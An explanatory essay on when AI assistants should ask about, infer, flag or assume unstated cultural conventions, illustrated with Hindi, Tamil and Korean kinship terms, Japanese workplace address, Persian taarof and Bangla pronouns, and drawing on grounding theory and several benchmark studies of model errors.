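# When an AI assistant should ask about unstated cultural conventions and when it should assume

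## Requests that depend on a custom the assistant cannot see

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude write messages, translate letters and give advice about dealing with other people. A good answer often depends on a custom, such as how a family addresses its older members or how employees address their managers. Users often don't mention the custom, so the assistant has to find out what it is, guess, or write an answer that works whatever the custom is.

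Suppose a user writes in English, "Write a short message in Hindi inviting my uncle to my wedding." Hindi has no single word for uncle: a father's elder brother is *tau*, a father's younger brother is *chacha*, a mother's brother is *mama*, and the husbands of aunts have words of their own. The assistant has to pick one of these words or leave the word out, which is also a choice about how to address a relative. Pardasani and Singh (2026) used this wording in *Recognized but Not Produced* to test whether language models would ask which uncle, give several terms, or fall back on a common one.

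The request lacks a detail only because Hindi has separate words for kinds of uncle that English covers with one. The user knows which uncle is coming, and an English invitation would need no more detail.

A request for an email to a supervisor in Japan also depends on customs the assistant cannot see. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) explains that Japanese employees adjust their wording to their rank and their relationship to the reader. Knowing that the supervisor is Japanese is not enough to choose the right form of address, because practice varies between firms. According to Rudlin Consulting's *The san-thing revisited*, older and more traditional companies still address seniors by job title, while others use the surname with *-san*, and some employees report that it depends on the department.

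A taxi driver in Iran ends a ride by saying "Be my guest this time," and the passenger asks an assistant how to reply. The offer is taarof, Persian ritual politeness. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) gives the expected response, which is to insist on paying. Accepting with a warm thank-you would be wrong here, though it would be polite in many countries.

### What the request leaves out

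An unstated convention is a custom that a request does not mention but that a good answer depends on. In the wedding invitation, it is the Hindi practice of naming an uncle by his exact place in the family.

An underspecified request leaves out something needed to choose between good answers. For example, a request for a Hindi invitation to "my uncle" doesn't specify whether he is the father's younger brother (*chacha*) or the mother's brother (*mama*). An invitation using either word can be good Hindi, but only one suits the user's uncle.

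Researchers define "underspecified" differently. *LHAW* (2026) reserves the term for requests that an assistant cannot fulfil at all without the missing information, and classes requests with several valid readings as ambiguous. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) calls a request ambiguous when it is unclear which problem the user means, and underspecified when the problem is clear but facts about the case are missing. The second definition fits the wedding invitation better, because it is clear what the user wants but not which uncle will read the invitation. The gap is easy to miss because an assistant can write a fluent invitation without that fact, and the English word "uncle" does not show that anything is missing, whereas the competing readings of an ambiguous sentence can be found in its wording.

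Whether a request is underspecified also depends on its context. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) applies the term when the request and the available context together fail to settle what the user intends. A request that is incomplete on its own can therefore be complete in a conversation where the user mentioned earlier that the only uncle on the guest list is their mother's brother.

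Useful requests leave most things implicit, usually without harm. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, point out that a prompt specifying every detail of a picture might have to grow as large as the picture. Problems arise when users leave out the wrong details, and they sometimes discover which ones only after reading an answer. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and an AI system that searches the literature and writes long answers. They examined 203 cases in which the researchers had reworded a query after getting an answer. In 176 of them, the final query contained information that the first had lacked, most often about scope, such as the place or population. Because Wen and colleagues selected conversations with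 rewording, the figure doesn't show how common gaps are overall, but it suggests that people who reword a query are usually adding missing information.

People also leave customs unstated because they overestimate how widely others share what they know. *Common ground*, a chapter of the psychologist Herbert Clark's book *Using Language* (1996), describes an experiment in which Columbia University students looked at pictures of public figures. About half could name General Alexander Haig, and those students expected many more of their fellow students to recognize him than the other students did. Someone who has spent ten years in a Japanese office may likewise not realize that an assistant would need to be told its forms of address.

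A silent assumption is a choice between possible conventions that the assistant makes without telling the user, whether or not it recognises that there was a choice. One assistant may notice that "uncle" has several Hindi translations and settle on *chacha* anyway, while another writes *chacha* with no sign of having noticed. The user sees the same Hindi message in both cases. Wen and colleagues first examine whether a system recognises that something is missing and then, separately, what it does about it.

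### Five possible responses

Faced with the wedding request, an assistant can do one of five things.

1. Ask. It puts a clarifying question to the user before writing anything. "How is he related to you?" may bring the reply "he's my dad's brother", which still leaves elder or younger open. "What do you call him?" may produce the Hindi word at once.
2. Infer from clues. If the user has already written about "my dad's little brother, who is flying in from Delhi", and no other uncle has come up, *chacha* is a good bet.
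3. State an assumption. The assistant writes the invitation with *chacha* and adds a line in English explaining that this is the word for a father's younger brother, and that *mama* should replace it if he is the mother's brother.
4. Offer alternatives. It writes the invitation once and lists a greeting for each kind of uncle, and the user picks.
5. Assume silently. It writes *chacha* and adds nothing.

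Inference is rarely certain, so an assistant that finds a clue to the user's custom can act on it and still add a line explaining its assumption. If the assistant leaves that line out and the assumption is right, the user gets exactly what they wanted with nothing extra to read, but an answer based on a wrong assumption looks just the same.

Whether the assistant should ask, state an assumption or offer alternatives depends on the situation. Asking the taxi passenger which custom applies would be useless, since the passenger is consulting the assistant because they are unsure what to say, and the driver is waiting. It would be much better for the assistant to say that the driver is probably being courteous and suggest offering the fare again. For the Japanese email, offering alternatives works well if only the form of address varies, but it becomes tiresome if the assistant has to write the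 whole email three times.

### Common ground and grounding

People have the same difficulty with one another and usually handle it without noticing. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) gives the standard account. Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that people share and believe they share. Grounding is how they add to it, checking as they go that each has understood the other.

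Clark and Brennan discuss a recorded exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and she says no. Clark and Brennan think that Alan had uttered the words but had not succeeded in asking anything until Barbara had cleared up what she missed. The usual view, that Alan asked a question and Barbara answered it, leaves out this step. They hold that every contribution to a conversation has two phases, in which one person presents something and the other gives evidence of having understood it. That evidence can be as slight as a nod or a reply that makes sense.

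People try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood "to a criterion sufficient for current purposes", and the criterion depends on the purpose. Most talk needs only the gist, but one wrong digit makes a phone number useless, so callers to British directory enquiries repeated the number back to the operator more than 70 percent of the time.

How people check understanding depends on the combined effort of both parties. In older accounts, the speaker was supposed to produce an utterance that the listener would understand fully and easily. Clark and Brennan object that speakers often lack the time for this, make mistakes, or do not know enough about the listener. They describe someone trying to identify an abstract figure for a partner, who said "the next one's the person ice skating that has two arms?" with a questioning tone. The tone is a try marker, which invites the partner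 to correct the description. The speaker might never have found a description that was certain to succeed alone, but with the partner's help it takes a second. A stated assumption works the same way in writing. The assistant offers *chacha* and flags it as provisional, and the user has to supply the missing fact only if the guess was wrong.

The medium also affects how much harm a mistake does. Clark and Brennan note that a faulty utterance can make the speaker look impolite. They argue that faults in email are harder to excuse, because the writer had time to revise, and that the damage is harder to repair. In the wedding invitation example, the user can correct the assistant with one typed line in the chat, but the uncle will read a wrong word in the invitation before anyone can fix it. A level of checking that would be ample for the chat can therefore be too low for the invitation. The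 purpose that sets the criterion for checking includes the person who will receive or be affected by what the assistant writes.

Users may also be unable to tell from the assistant's reply that it misunderstood them. In ordinary conversation, people judge whether a listener understood by whether the reply makes sense. A tidy Hindi invitation looks like a sensible reply, but the user who asked for it may not read Hindi well enough to notice that the assistant has taken their mother's brother for their father's. Asking first helps, but the user can answer "my mother's brother" and still get the wrong word. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) apply grounding theory to assistants' clarifying questions and stress that grounding establishes enough understanding to carry on, not that what follows is right.

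### What a relative knows and the assistant does not

Clark divides common ground into two kinds. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, such as the speakers of a language or the employees of a firm. Personal common ground comes from things two people have done, seen or talked about together, so strangers have none and people who are close have a great deal.

A cousin who agreed to write the wedding invitation would speak the language and would have often heard the user greet this uncle at family dinners. A colleague in the Japanese firm would have seen how people in that department write to that supervisor. Neither would need to ask, and it would be a little strange if they did.

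At the start of a new conversation, an assistant is a stranger to the user. It may know a great deal about Hindi speakers and Japanese offices, but this general knowledge does not automatically become common ground. On Clark's account, people treat something as common ground only when they believe they have a proper shared basis for it, and there is very little basis before the user has given any background.

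People quickly use a stranger's accent, clothes and surroundings to judge which communities the stranger belongs to, but a typed request provides none of these cues. Clark recounts an experiment in which a Harvard student asked pedestrians in Boston the way to a nearby department store. When he used a local accent, they gave him brief directions. When he said he was from out of town, or put on a rural Missouri accent, they gave longer directions with more landmarks. The pedestrians adjusted to what he was likely to know, and in the Missouri case they judged this from his accent alone. A request typed in standard English for a message in Hindi to an uncle suggests some tie to Hindi speakers, but it doesn't show whether the uncle is the mother's brother or the father's.

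Some assistants keep notes about a user between sessions, which only partly closes the gap. *Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (2026) investigates whether shared understanding survives when a system compresses a conversation into stored memory and retrieves it later. The distinction in its title follows from the theory that something enters common ground only once both sides have given enough evidence that they understand and accept it. A stored note that the user has an uncle on the father's side may well help the assistant choose a word. But a user who does not know about the note cannot rely on it or point out that this invitation is for a different uncle.

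### Why both errors matter

When a silent assumption is wrong, much of the harm falls on the person who made the request and on the recipient, who had no part in the conversation. The uncle opens an invitation that calls him the wrong kind of uncle. Tenzer and colleagues warn that poor cultural adaptation can make a sender look rude or overly casual and can damage working relationships. The supervisor in Japan will probably blame the employee for the tone, since the employee's name is at the bottom. The assistant may never learn of the mistake, and the employee won't either if the supervisor is too polite to object.

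*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* observes that an assumption made early in a conversation affects every later turn and may come to light only in the final answer, if at all. If the assistant assumes *chacha* without saying so, a user who later requests a seating card and a thank-you note could end up with the word on those too.

A needless question does less harm, but it always takes some effort to answer, and people turn to an assistant to save effort. Before writing two sentences of Hindi, an assistant could ask about the uncle's place in the family, the date, the venue, the tone and whether his wife is invited, but answering all this might take the user more effort than phoning him. M R and colleagues treat the number of questions a user will put up with as limited. On that view, a trivial question can use up the patience needed for an important one. Over-asking means asking questions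 that burden the user more than they improve the result. It includes asking questions the user cannot answer. For example, a new employee writing to a Japanese supervisor for the first time may not know which form of address the department prefers.

A low rate of wrong silent assumptions is weak evidence of good judgement unless the rate of needless questions is also known, because an assistant could avoid every such assumption by always asking. The same is true of a low rate of needless questions, which an assistant could achieve by never asking.

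## Missing facts, missing local rules and missing knowledge

An assistant may address an uncle by the wrong word because it lacks a fact about the user's life, a rule that only one family follows, or enough knowledge of the language. The error looks the same in all three cases, but a clarifying question helps more in some than in others.

A missing fact is something about the user's situation, such as which uncle will receive the invitation. If the assistant can correctly use all the Hindi words for uncles, it only has to ask which uncle the user means, and the user nearly always knows.

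A missing local rule is a custom of one family, office or town that no public source records. Perhaps everyone in the family calls this uncle by a childhood nickname, and an invitation with the correct kinship term would sound stiff to him. Asking the user usually works here too, because most people know the habits of their own family. It fails with newcomers. Someone writing to a fiancé's uncle for the first time would have to ask the fiancé.

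Missing knowledge is a gap in the model. Dictionaries or etiquette guides document the convention, but the model has not learned it or fails to apply it. Asking the user fixes this only if they can supply the convention. Many people request a message in Hindi because their own Hindi is weak. They can answer "he's my father's elder brother" but may not know that the Hindi word is *tau*.

Someone would look for a missing fact in the user's own life, ask people in the household or office about a local rule, and check a reference book for missing knowledge. One request can involve all three. In the email to a Japanese supervisor, the supervisor's rank is a fact, the department's choice between job titles and *-san* is a local rule, and the Japanese word for that rank is knowledge found in a dictionary. The user can explain the rank and the department's habit, but the model still has to get the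 title right.

### The facts behind a kinship term

Kinship terms show how much the missing facts vary from one language to another. The terms below come from a list that Pardasani and Singh compiled to test language models. Two native speakers of each language checked the list. The last row, for the user's own elder brother, shows a distinction that the words for uncles don't make.

| Relative | Hindi | Tamil | Korean |
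|---|---|---|---|
| Father's elder brother | *tau* | *periyappa* | *keun-abeoji* |
| Father's younger brother | *chacha* | *chithappa* | *samchon* |
| Mother's brother | *mama* | *mama* or *maaman* | *oe-samchon* |
| User's own elder brother | *bhaiya* or *bhai* | *anna* | *hyung* if the user is male, *oppa* if female |

In all three languages, the word for a parent's brother depends on the side of the family and, only on the father's side, on whether the uncle is older than the father. The user's gender determines the Korean word for an elder brother but does not affect any of the words for uncles.

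Korean may also require knowing whether an uncle is married. Indiana University's *Korean Kinship Terms* gives *samchon* for a father's unmarried brother. Once he marries, he becomes "big father" (*keun-abeoji*) if he is older than the father and "little father" (*jageun-abeoji*) if he is younger. On that account, an assistant given only "my father's younger brother" would still have to ask whether he is married before choosing the word.

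English speakers also call an aunt's husband "uncle", which adds two Hindi words and brings the total to five. *Phupha* is the father's sister's husband, and *mausa* is the mother's sister's husband. In Tamil, *mama* can mean either aunt's husband or the mother's brother. If the assistant asks "Is he your father's brother?" and the user says no, it can write *mama* in Tamil, but in Hindi it still has three words to choose from. The most useful question therefore depends on the language of the message, and the assistant can only think of it if it knows that language's distinctions. A model that has never learned that Korean has different words for married and unmarried uncles will not realize it needs to ask whether the uncle is married.

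Linguists call the absence of a word for a concept a lexical gap. Hindi, for example, has no word for "cousin". In *Using Linguistic Typology to Enrich Multilingual Lexicons*, Khishigsuren, Bella and colleagues (2022) count a gap when speakers can express a concept only by freely combining words, as English speakers do with "father's elder brother". Their database of 198 kinship concepts, drawn from ethnographic surveys, Wiktionary and native speakers, records 1,911 words and 37,370 gaps across 699 languages. There are so many gaps partly because the database includes fine distinctions that only some languages make, so every language lacks words for most of the concepts.

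Most of these gaps cause an assistant no trouble. Translating *tau* as "uncle" loses a detail but adds nothing false. An assistant has difficulty when it must replace a general word with a specific one, because it then has to add information that the request did not contain. Northern Sami divides "uncle" into three words, much as Hindi does, and some languages divide "cousin" into as many as 16. Khishigsuren and colleagues point out that a translator can sometimes avoid this problem by choosing a broader word. Hungarian has no general word for "brother" but has one for "sibling", *testvér*. Mongolian has neither, and a still broader word such as "relative" may sound odd.

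Writing in some languages requires facts that users may have to look up. Banjarese, a language of southern Borneo, has one word for a parent's eldest sibling (*julak*), another for the second eldest (*gulu*) and a third for the middle one (*angah*). An assistant writing to a user's aunt in Banjarese would need to know her birth order among her siblings. Khalilia, Bella and colleagues (2023) collected these words from a native speaker for *Lexical Diversity in Kinship Across Languages and Dialects* and found none of the three concepts in the databases they had started from.

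Knowing the language may not be enough either, because dialects differ. Gulf Arabic has a word for a mother's elder brother, while Palestinian, Syrian and Moroccan speakers use one word for all her brothers. Khalilia and colleagues compared seven Arabic dialects. Egyptian had the most kinship terms, and only 47.1 percent of the concepts it could name had a word in all seven dialects. The figure relies on one contributor per dialect, whose answers an expert checked, and the Tunisian list was short enough to keep the overlap below half by itself. Still, a request for "a message in Arabic to my uncle" doesn't specify the dialect or which uncle is meant, and for a Gulf family it may also matter whether he is older than the user's mother.

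### Customs that only the family knows

A model could learn every term in these databases and still choose the wrong one for a particular family. In *가족 간의 언어 예절* ("Language Etiquette Within the Family"), Chae Wan (채완), a professor of Korean at Dongduk Women's University, reviews the official guide to polite Korean that the National Institute of Korean Language published in 2011. Chae observes that forms of address vary by region and by household. It is hard to persuade a family to give up a form it has used for generations just because the standard differs. Chae adds that a few experts cannot work out what people say at home from their own intuition and experience, and calls for a broad survey across regions, sexes and generations. A language model trained mainly on published text has much the same difficulty working out what families say at home.

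According to the guide, a woman should address her husband's younger sister as *agassi* or *agissi*. Chae says many women dislike these words because servants once used them for their employers' families, and because the words sound wrong for a sister-in-law who has married and grown old. They often say *gomo* instead, their children's word for her. Similarly, *samchon*, the word for a father's younger brother, is replacing the official terms for a husband's younger brother. A user who asks for help writing to "my *samchon*" might therefore mean her uncle or her brother-in-law.

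Some of these customs are disputed. In *'Doryeonnim' and 'Agassi'*, Heo quotes a newly married woman of 30 who finds it strange to call her husband's brother *doryeonnim*, a respectful title, when he is younger than she is. In *Have You Tried Calling Mr. OO Instead of 'Doryeonnim'?*, Han describes advice that the Seoul Foundation of Women and Family issued for the 2020 autumn holiday. It proposes using names for these in-laws and calling both grandmothers *halmeoni*, without the prefix *oe-* that traditionally marks the mother's side. The official guide therefore doesn't reliably show which terms a particular user prefers. A model that follows it would give some users a word they have deliberately dropped, but the foundation's newer advice would surprise others.

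"What do you call her?" is a good question in such cases. It gets the family's own word without making the user explain the relationship or defend the choice, and if the user can spell the word, the assistant doesn't need to know it already. The question doesn't work when the user has never addressed the relative in that language. The assistant then has to fall back on asking how the two are related and choose the standard term itself.

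### Errors that remain after the user has answered

Once the user has explained the relationship, the assistant still has to choose the right word. In December 2021, Khishigsuren and colleagues gave Google Translate the sentence "My brother is three years younger than me." The Hungarian, Japanese, Korean and Mongolian translations all meant that the speaker's elder brother was three years younger. The Korean one used *hyung*, which also implied that the speaker was a man. The English sentence already made clear that the brother was younger, and Indiana University lists a single Korean word for a younger brother, used by both men and women. The request included all the necessary information, so there was no need to ask the user anything.

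Current language models make similar mistakes. Pardasani and Singh tested five open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on 25 family relationships in Hindi, Tamil and Korean by having them write short birthday greetings and wedding invitations. Some prompts said only "uncle", "aunt" or "grandmother", while others gave the full relationship, such as "my father's elder brother". Where the word depends on who is speaking, the prompt also identified the speaker, for example "I am the wife." Each model answered all 300 prompts three times, for a total of 4,500 messages across the five models.

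When the prompt stated the relationship, GLM-5.1 produced an accepted term in 72.29 percent of its messages. The rate was 48.70 percent for Kimi-K2.6, 40.48 percent for Sarvam-M, 35.06 percent for GPT-OSS-120B and 24.24 percent for Llama-3.3-70B. Rates were almost the same for birthday greetings and invitations.

These prompts contain what a user would say in reply to a good clarifying question, so the scores roughly indicate how the models would do if they had asked which relative the user meant and received a full answer. On that reading, even the best of the five models would have failed to write an accepted term more than a quarter of the time. The benchmark included no closed commercial models, so we can't use it to estimate how often the best-known assistants make the same mistakes.

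Some models appeared to ignore the most important part of the answer. GPT-OSS-120B used *dadiji*, the word for a father's mother, in Hindi messages to a mother's mother. Across five pairs of relatives who differ only in the side of the family, such as the two grandmothers, this model's accuracy in Hindi was 90 percentage points higher for the father's side. If a user had explained that the invitation was for their mother's mother, the model would probably still have addressed it to their father's mother.

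The bias varies by model and language. GLM-5.1 showed a difference of only 3.3 points in Hindi, and the average difference in Korean across all five models was 4 points. The Tamil results indicate how noisy these numbers are. In four of the five pairs, Tamil uses the same word for both relatives, such as *paati* for both grandmothers, yet the models still scored 9.2 points higher on average for the father's side. The Hindi average of 43.3 points is far too large to attribute to noise, but the Korean difference may be only noise.

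Pardasani and Singh tested whether the models might have written the wrong words because they had never learned the right ones. They gave two of the models multiple-choice questions on the same relationships. One question asked for the Hindi term for a father's younger brother and offered the words for a nephew, a father's elder brother, a father's younger brother and a mother's sister. GPT-OSS-120B chose correctly in 90.67 percent of the 75 cases where it gave a usable answer, but it produced an accepted term in 36.00 percent of its messages about the same relationships. Llama-3.3-70B chose correctly in 77.92 percent of cases and produced an accepted term in 24.24 percent of its messages.

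The size of the difference overstates the evidence that the models know the words but fail to use them, as can also happen with measurement units. The right answer was always among the four options, and the wrong ones were often distant relatives that a model could rule out without knowing the exact term. A model can also choose a letter without spelling the term or writing in Hindi, Tamil or Korean script. Llama-3.3-70B wrote no Korean script in any of its 162 Korean messages that stated the relationship. It mixed Korean in Latin letters with English explanations, and all 162 messages counted as failures. In Hindi and Tamil alone, it produced an accepted term in 112 of 300 messages, or 37 percent.

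Asking the user about the relationship does not fix the error, whether the model never learned the word or just fails to produce it. Asking for the word itself might, but users make mistakes too. When Khalilia and colleagues collected Arabic kinship terms, their Algerian contributor was a native speaker who could consult dictionaries, yet an expert rejected four of the contributor's 28 words. The researchers traced such errors to contributors misunderstanding the descriptions of the relatives. A user answering an assistant's question in a hurry would probably be no more accurate.

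Looking the word up is more promising. In a small pilot, Pardasani and Singh connected a different model to a database of kinship terms. The model then wrote *tauji*, the respectful form of *tau*, and the Korean *oe-halmeoni*. It had missed both without the database. They report only these two examples and do not treat them as evidence that the method works in general.

A lookup can also mislead the assistant if the source is inaccurate. Two versions of the Arabic WordNet, a dictionary database for computers, translate English "uncle" with the word for a father's brother, and its Indonesian counterpart translates "sister" with a word for an elder sibling. An assistant that relied on these entries would repeat their compilers' unstated assumptions. It could instead show the user several terms with their meanings, though this helps only if the list is right.

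### What the kinship benchmark cannot measure

A simple program scored the messages by looking for one of the accepted spellings anywhere in the text. It gave no credit for a correct word in Latin letters, or for a regional or inflected form missing from its list. Some of the messages it passed may also have been wrong. Nearly a third of the passing messages that had stated the relationship contained at least one other kinship term, and the program did not check which term addressed the relative. It also ignored word boundaries, so it would have passed a Korean message that called a father's younger brother *oe-samchon*, the word for a mother's brother, because that word contains the accepted term *samchon*. No one has checked a sample of the messages by hand, so the size of these errors is unknown.

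The list of accepted terms is also stricter than Korean usage. Plain *halmeoni* for a mother's mother counted as an error, although the Seoul foundation recommends it. For a husband's sister's husband, the published list gives only *seobang-nim*. Chae explains that Korean traditionally had no form of address for this relative, because a woman and her husband's brother-in-law were supposed to keep their distance. The official guide later settled on *seobangnim* if he ranks below the speaker and *ajubeonim* if he ranks above. The prompt was meant to be complete, but it did not mention his rank, so the models lacked a fact they needed. They got this relationship right in only 4.44 percent of messages across the three languages, and some of the Korean messages marked wrong may have been acceptable Korean.

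Even with these flaws, the scores probably reflect many real mistakes. Among the failed responses to prompts that stated the relationship, 52 percent contained a different kinship term from the list. Some of those terms may have appeared harmlessly in an explanation, but most probably did not. Another 27 percent were in the right script but contained no term that the program recognized, which could mean anything from a missing form of address to a valid regional word.

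The benchmark does not show how often models ask, even though some of its prompts, like the wedding request, said only "uncle". The program compared each reply with a single expected term, so it could mark an invitation to *mama* as wrong when the expected term was *chacha*, although either could have been right. It also counted a question with no kinship term as a failure.

The published totals imply that 722 of the 2,190 replies to these vaguer prompts contained the expected term. Of the rest, 925 contained another term from the list, 328 were in the right script but had no listed term, and 215 had no text in the requested script. A clarifying question in English with no Hindi words would be counted in the last group, along with Korean messages in Latin letters. One that listed several words for uncle in Hindi script could be counted among the 925, or even pass. Pardasani and Singh leave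 it to future work to distinguish clarifying questions and lists of alternatives from unjustified defaults.

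## Errors in etiquette and workplace messages

A user can correct a wrong kinship term by replacing one word, but a message that is courteous by English standards can break the recipient's rules of politeness from beginning to end. Those rules can determine whether a reply should accept or refuse, how much it should apologise, and which form of "you" appears in every sentence.

### Taarof and the taxi driver

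In taarof, people make offers they expect others to decline, and at first decline offers they mean to accept. Hosts press food on guests, guests refuse it, and people play down compliments they receive. The taxi driver's offer of a free ride is part of the same custom.

Under the rules, whether to refuse a drink at first when it is offered at work depends on who is offering and why. An employee whose boss offers to pour them a coffee should decline at first. But if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting and offers some to the chief executive, the chief executive should accept, because refusing could seem disrespectful.

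Gohari Sadr and colleagues published TaarofBench, a benchmark of 450 such scenes, in September 2025. Each scene gives the place, the two roles, the situation and the first speaker's line, and the model replies as the other person. Persian custom calls for taarof in 70 percent of the scenes, and in the rest it would be out of place. GPT-4 judged whether each reply followed custom, using expectations the researchers drew from academic and cultural sources. The researchers also labelled 50 replies themselves and agreed with GPT-4 on 94 percent of them.

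The study tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama 3 8B with extra training on Persian text. It also gave 30 of the scenes to 33 people: 11 native Persian speakers, 11 heritage speakers (people with a family background in the language) and 11 non-Iranians.

| Who replied | Correct where taarof was expected | Correct where taarof was out of place |
|---|---|---|
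| The five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |
| Native speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |

The models did about as well as people who had not grown up with the custom. Their high scores in the last column don't show that they can tell when to drop taarof, because a model with no knowledge of taarof would also reply directly and be right. The human figures are rough because each group had only 11 people, but the difference between 42 and 82 percent is too large to be explained by the small sample. Native speakers got nearly a fifth of the scenes wrong, so a fair target for a model is about 82 percent.

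Most of the wrong replies were polite. An automatic classifier rated 84.5 percent of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7 percent met Persian cultural expectations. Typical errors were accepting an offer immediately, thanking someone for a compliment and making a request directly. A developer who checked replies with an ordinary politeness score would miss most of these errors, as would a user who read for tone.

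Some of the correct replies relied on a false rule. The researchers wrote 110 pairs of scenes that differed only in whether the other speaker was a man or a woman. GPT-4o gave the expected reply in 43.6 percent of the scenes with a woman and 30.9 percent of those with a man, and Claude 3.5 Haiku showed a similar difference. In one restaurant scene, GPT-4o insisted on paying because it was customary "for the man to cover the meal", but taarof calls for insisting regardless of the other person's gender. A user who learned the custom from that reply would think it correct to let a male friend pay.

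### Naming the country and writing in the language

The standard prompts already said "in Iran", so asking the user where a scene took place would not have helped the models. When Gohari Sadr and colleagues removed those words, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3 hardly changed, so these models had been making little use of the country's name. The two smaller models relied on it more, with Llama 3 losing 11.7 percentage points and Dorna losing 4.5.

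Translating the scenes into Persian made a much bigger difference. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6 to 68.6 percent, GPT-4o gained 33.1 points and Claude 3.5 Haiku gained 25.2. The larger models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that didn't show up in their English answers.

This is a problem for the passenger in the taxi, who is probably typing in English because they don't speak Persian. Asking which country they are in would only get the answer "Iran", which the models were already given in the test. An assistant could perhaps work out the reply in Persian and then translate it, but the benchmark did not test this.

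On held-out test scenes where taarof was expected, Llama 3 8B scored 37.2 percent. Twelve worked examples in the prompt raised this to 57.6 percent, and training on pairs of good and bad replies raised it to 79.5 percent, close to the native speakers' score. All five models date from 2024, so current assistants may well do better. The test also had the model play the passenger, whereas a real passenger would ask it for advice, and such a request may lead a model to take local custom into account when role-play does not.

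### Three words for "you"

Bangla has three words for "you". *Apni* is for elders, people in authority and strangers; *tumi* is for peers and for polite talk to someone junior; and *tui* is for close friends, siblings and children. An assistant that translates an English message into Bangla has to choose one, and the English text won't show which one fits.

*BanglaSocialBench* (Sijan, Rifat and colleagues, March 2026) tested twelve models from 2024 and 2025 on scenes from Bangladeshi families, offices, hospitals and universities. The results cover pronouns, titles and other forms of address. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose an acceptable form in 81 percent of cases, GPT-4o in 79 percent, Claude Sonnet 4 in 75 percent and Llama 3 8B in 46 percent.

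When they chose the wrong pronoun, most of the models were usually too formal. DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemma 3 12B often wrote *apni* where Bangladeshis would say *tumi* or *tui*. The models made more mistakes in informal settings and when an older person addressed a younger one, and did better when someone addressed a superior. They are therefore more likely to be too formal in a manager's note to a young assistant, or a message between colleagues who are old friends, than to get the pronoun wrong in an email to a boss. Excess formality is usually easier to forgive than disrespect, but a friend suddenly addressed as *apni* may think they have caused offence.

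Native speakers accepted two pronouns in 157 of the 590 pronoun scenes. Sijan and colleagues could see how much probability six of the models gave each option. Five of the six typically put almost all of it on a single pronoun, just as firmly in scenes with two acceptable answers as in scenes with one. Either pronoun was fine in those 157 scenes, so favoring one was not a mistake. But an assistant that asked only when its own probabilities were divided would almost never ask about a Bangla pronoun, even if the right one depended on a friendship the user hadn't mentioned.

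Japanese verbs mark respect through a system of honorific forms called *keigo*, but English verbs don't. According to *JP-TL-Bench* (2026), systems that translate English into Japanese often produce text that is too casual or misuses *keigo* unless they are told which level of formality to use.

*Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a newer benchmark that covers office hierarchy. In one example, a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager, and the model chooses among verb forms that mean the same thing but show different degrees of respect. Other items require a refusal and include direct refusals that are good Japanese but socially wrong. The honorific items test knowledge of the language because they specify who is speaking to whom. A model could answer all of them correctly and still need to ask a real user whether "Tanaka" is a client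 or a colleague.

### Emails to a Japanese supervisor

Tenzer and colleagues studied what happens when a model is told who the reader is. Native English speakers at a large technology company wrote five emails from an employee to a supervisor: a request for a longer deadline, a refusal of an invitation to an after-hours event, a disagreement with a timeline, an apology for sending wrong data and a thank-you note. A February 2025 version of GPT-4.5 translated each email into Japanese under each of three prompts.

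The first prompt asked only for a translation. The second told the model that a US employee was writing to a Japanese supervisor, gave it the role of an experienced translator who knew Japanese business etiquette, and asked for a polite, respectful tone. The third added explicit rules, such as using the supervisor's surname with a job title, opening and closing with set phrases, and avoiding direct refusals.

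A native speaker of Japanese then marked the features of each translation. These are some of the totals across the five emails.

| Feature | English originals | Translation only | Reader described | Rules added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First names | 10 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Surnames | 0 | 0 | 12 | 11 |
| Job titles | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Intensifiers, mostly of apology or thanks | 6 | 7 | 12 | 12 |
| Self-deprecating remarks | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
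| Attempts to secure agreement in advance | 4 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

With the bare request, GPT-4.5 kept the American first names and added a respectful suffix such as *-san*. When the prompt described the reader, the model switched to surnames, strengthened the apologies and thanks, and stopped thanking the supervisor in advance for agreeing. It used job titles only when the prompt gave the rule. (The five first names in the last column come from signatures with the sender's full name.) The level of directness hardly changed under any prompt, even when the prompt explained that Japanese business communication is often indirect. The switch from first names to surnames is clear, but with five emails and one translation per prompt, the small differences in the table mean little.

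Fifty native speakers of Japanese rated all fifteen translations for politeness, directness and formality. The average rating was 5.52 out of 7 for the bare request, 5.72 when the prompt described the reader and 5.83 when it added the rules. Both improvements over the bare request were statistically significant, but the difference between the two fuller prompts was not. Willingness to do what the email asked rose from 5.41 to 5.55 and then 5.64, and only the full rise from 5.41 to 5.64 was significant.

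These gains are modest. Readers already found the bare translations fairly appropriate, even with first names. They were also judging an imaginary employee's email in an online survey, and a supervisor who received one from a real subordinate might be harsher, or might make allowances for a foreigner. *PragAlign* (2026), a system that helps people write replies, also had an unclear result with Japanese judgments. It ranked significantly above both comparison systems in Chinese, but there was no significant overall difference in Japanese.

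An assistant could ask "Who will read this?", and the answer "my supervisor in Tokyo" would supply much of what the second prompt added. It's hard to say how much of the improvement would follow, because the same prompt also assigned the translator role and requested a polite tone, and Tenzer and colleagues did not test these separately. GPT-4.5 could also have guessed from the bare request that the reader was a Japanese superior. Someone who wants an email in Japanese is probably writing to a Japanese reader, and the first email mentions a report "you asked me to put together". A developer might get much of the benefit by instructing the assistant to think about the reader every time, which requires nothing from the user.

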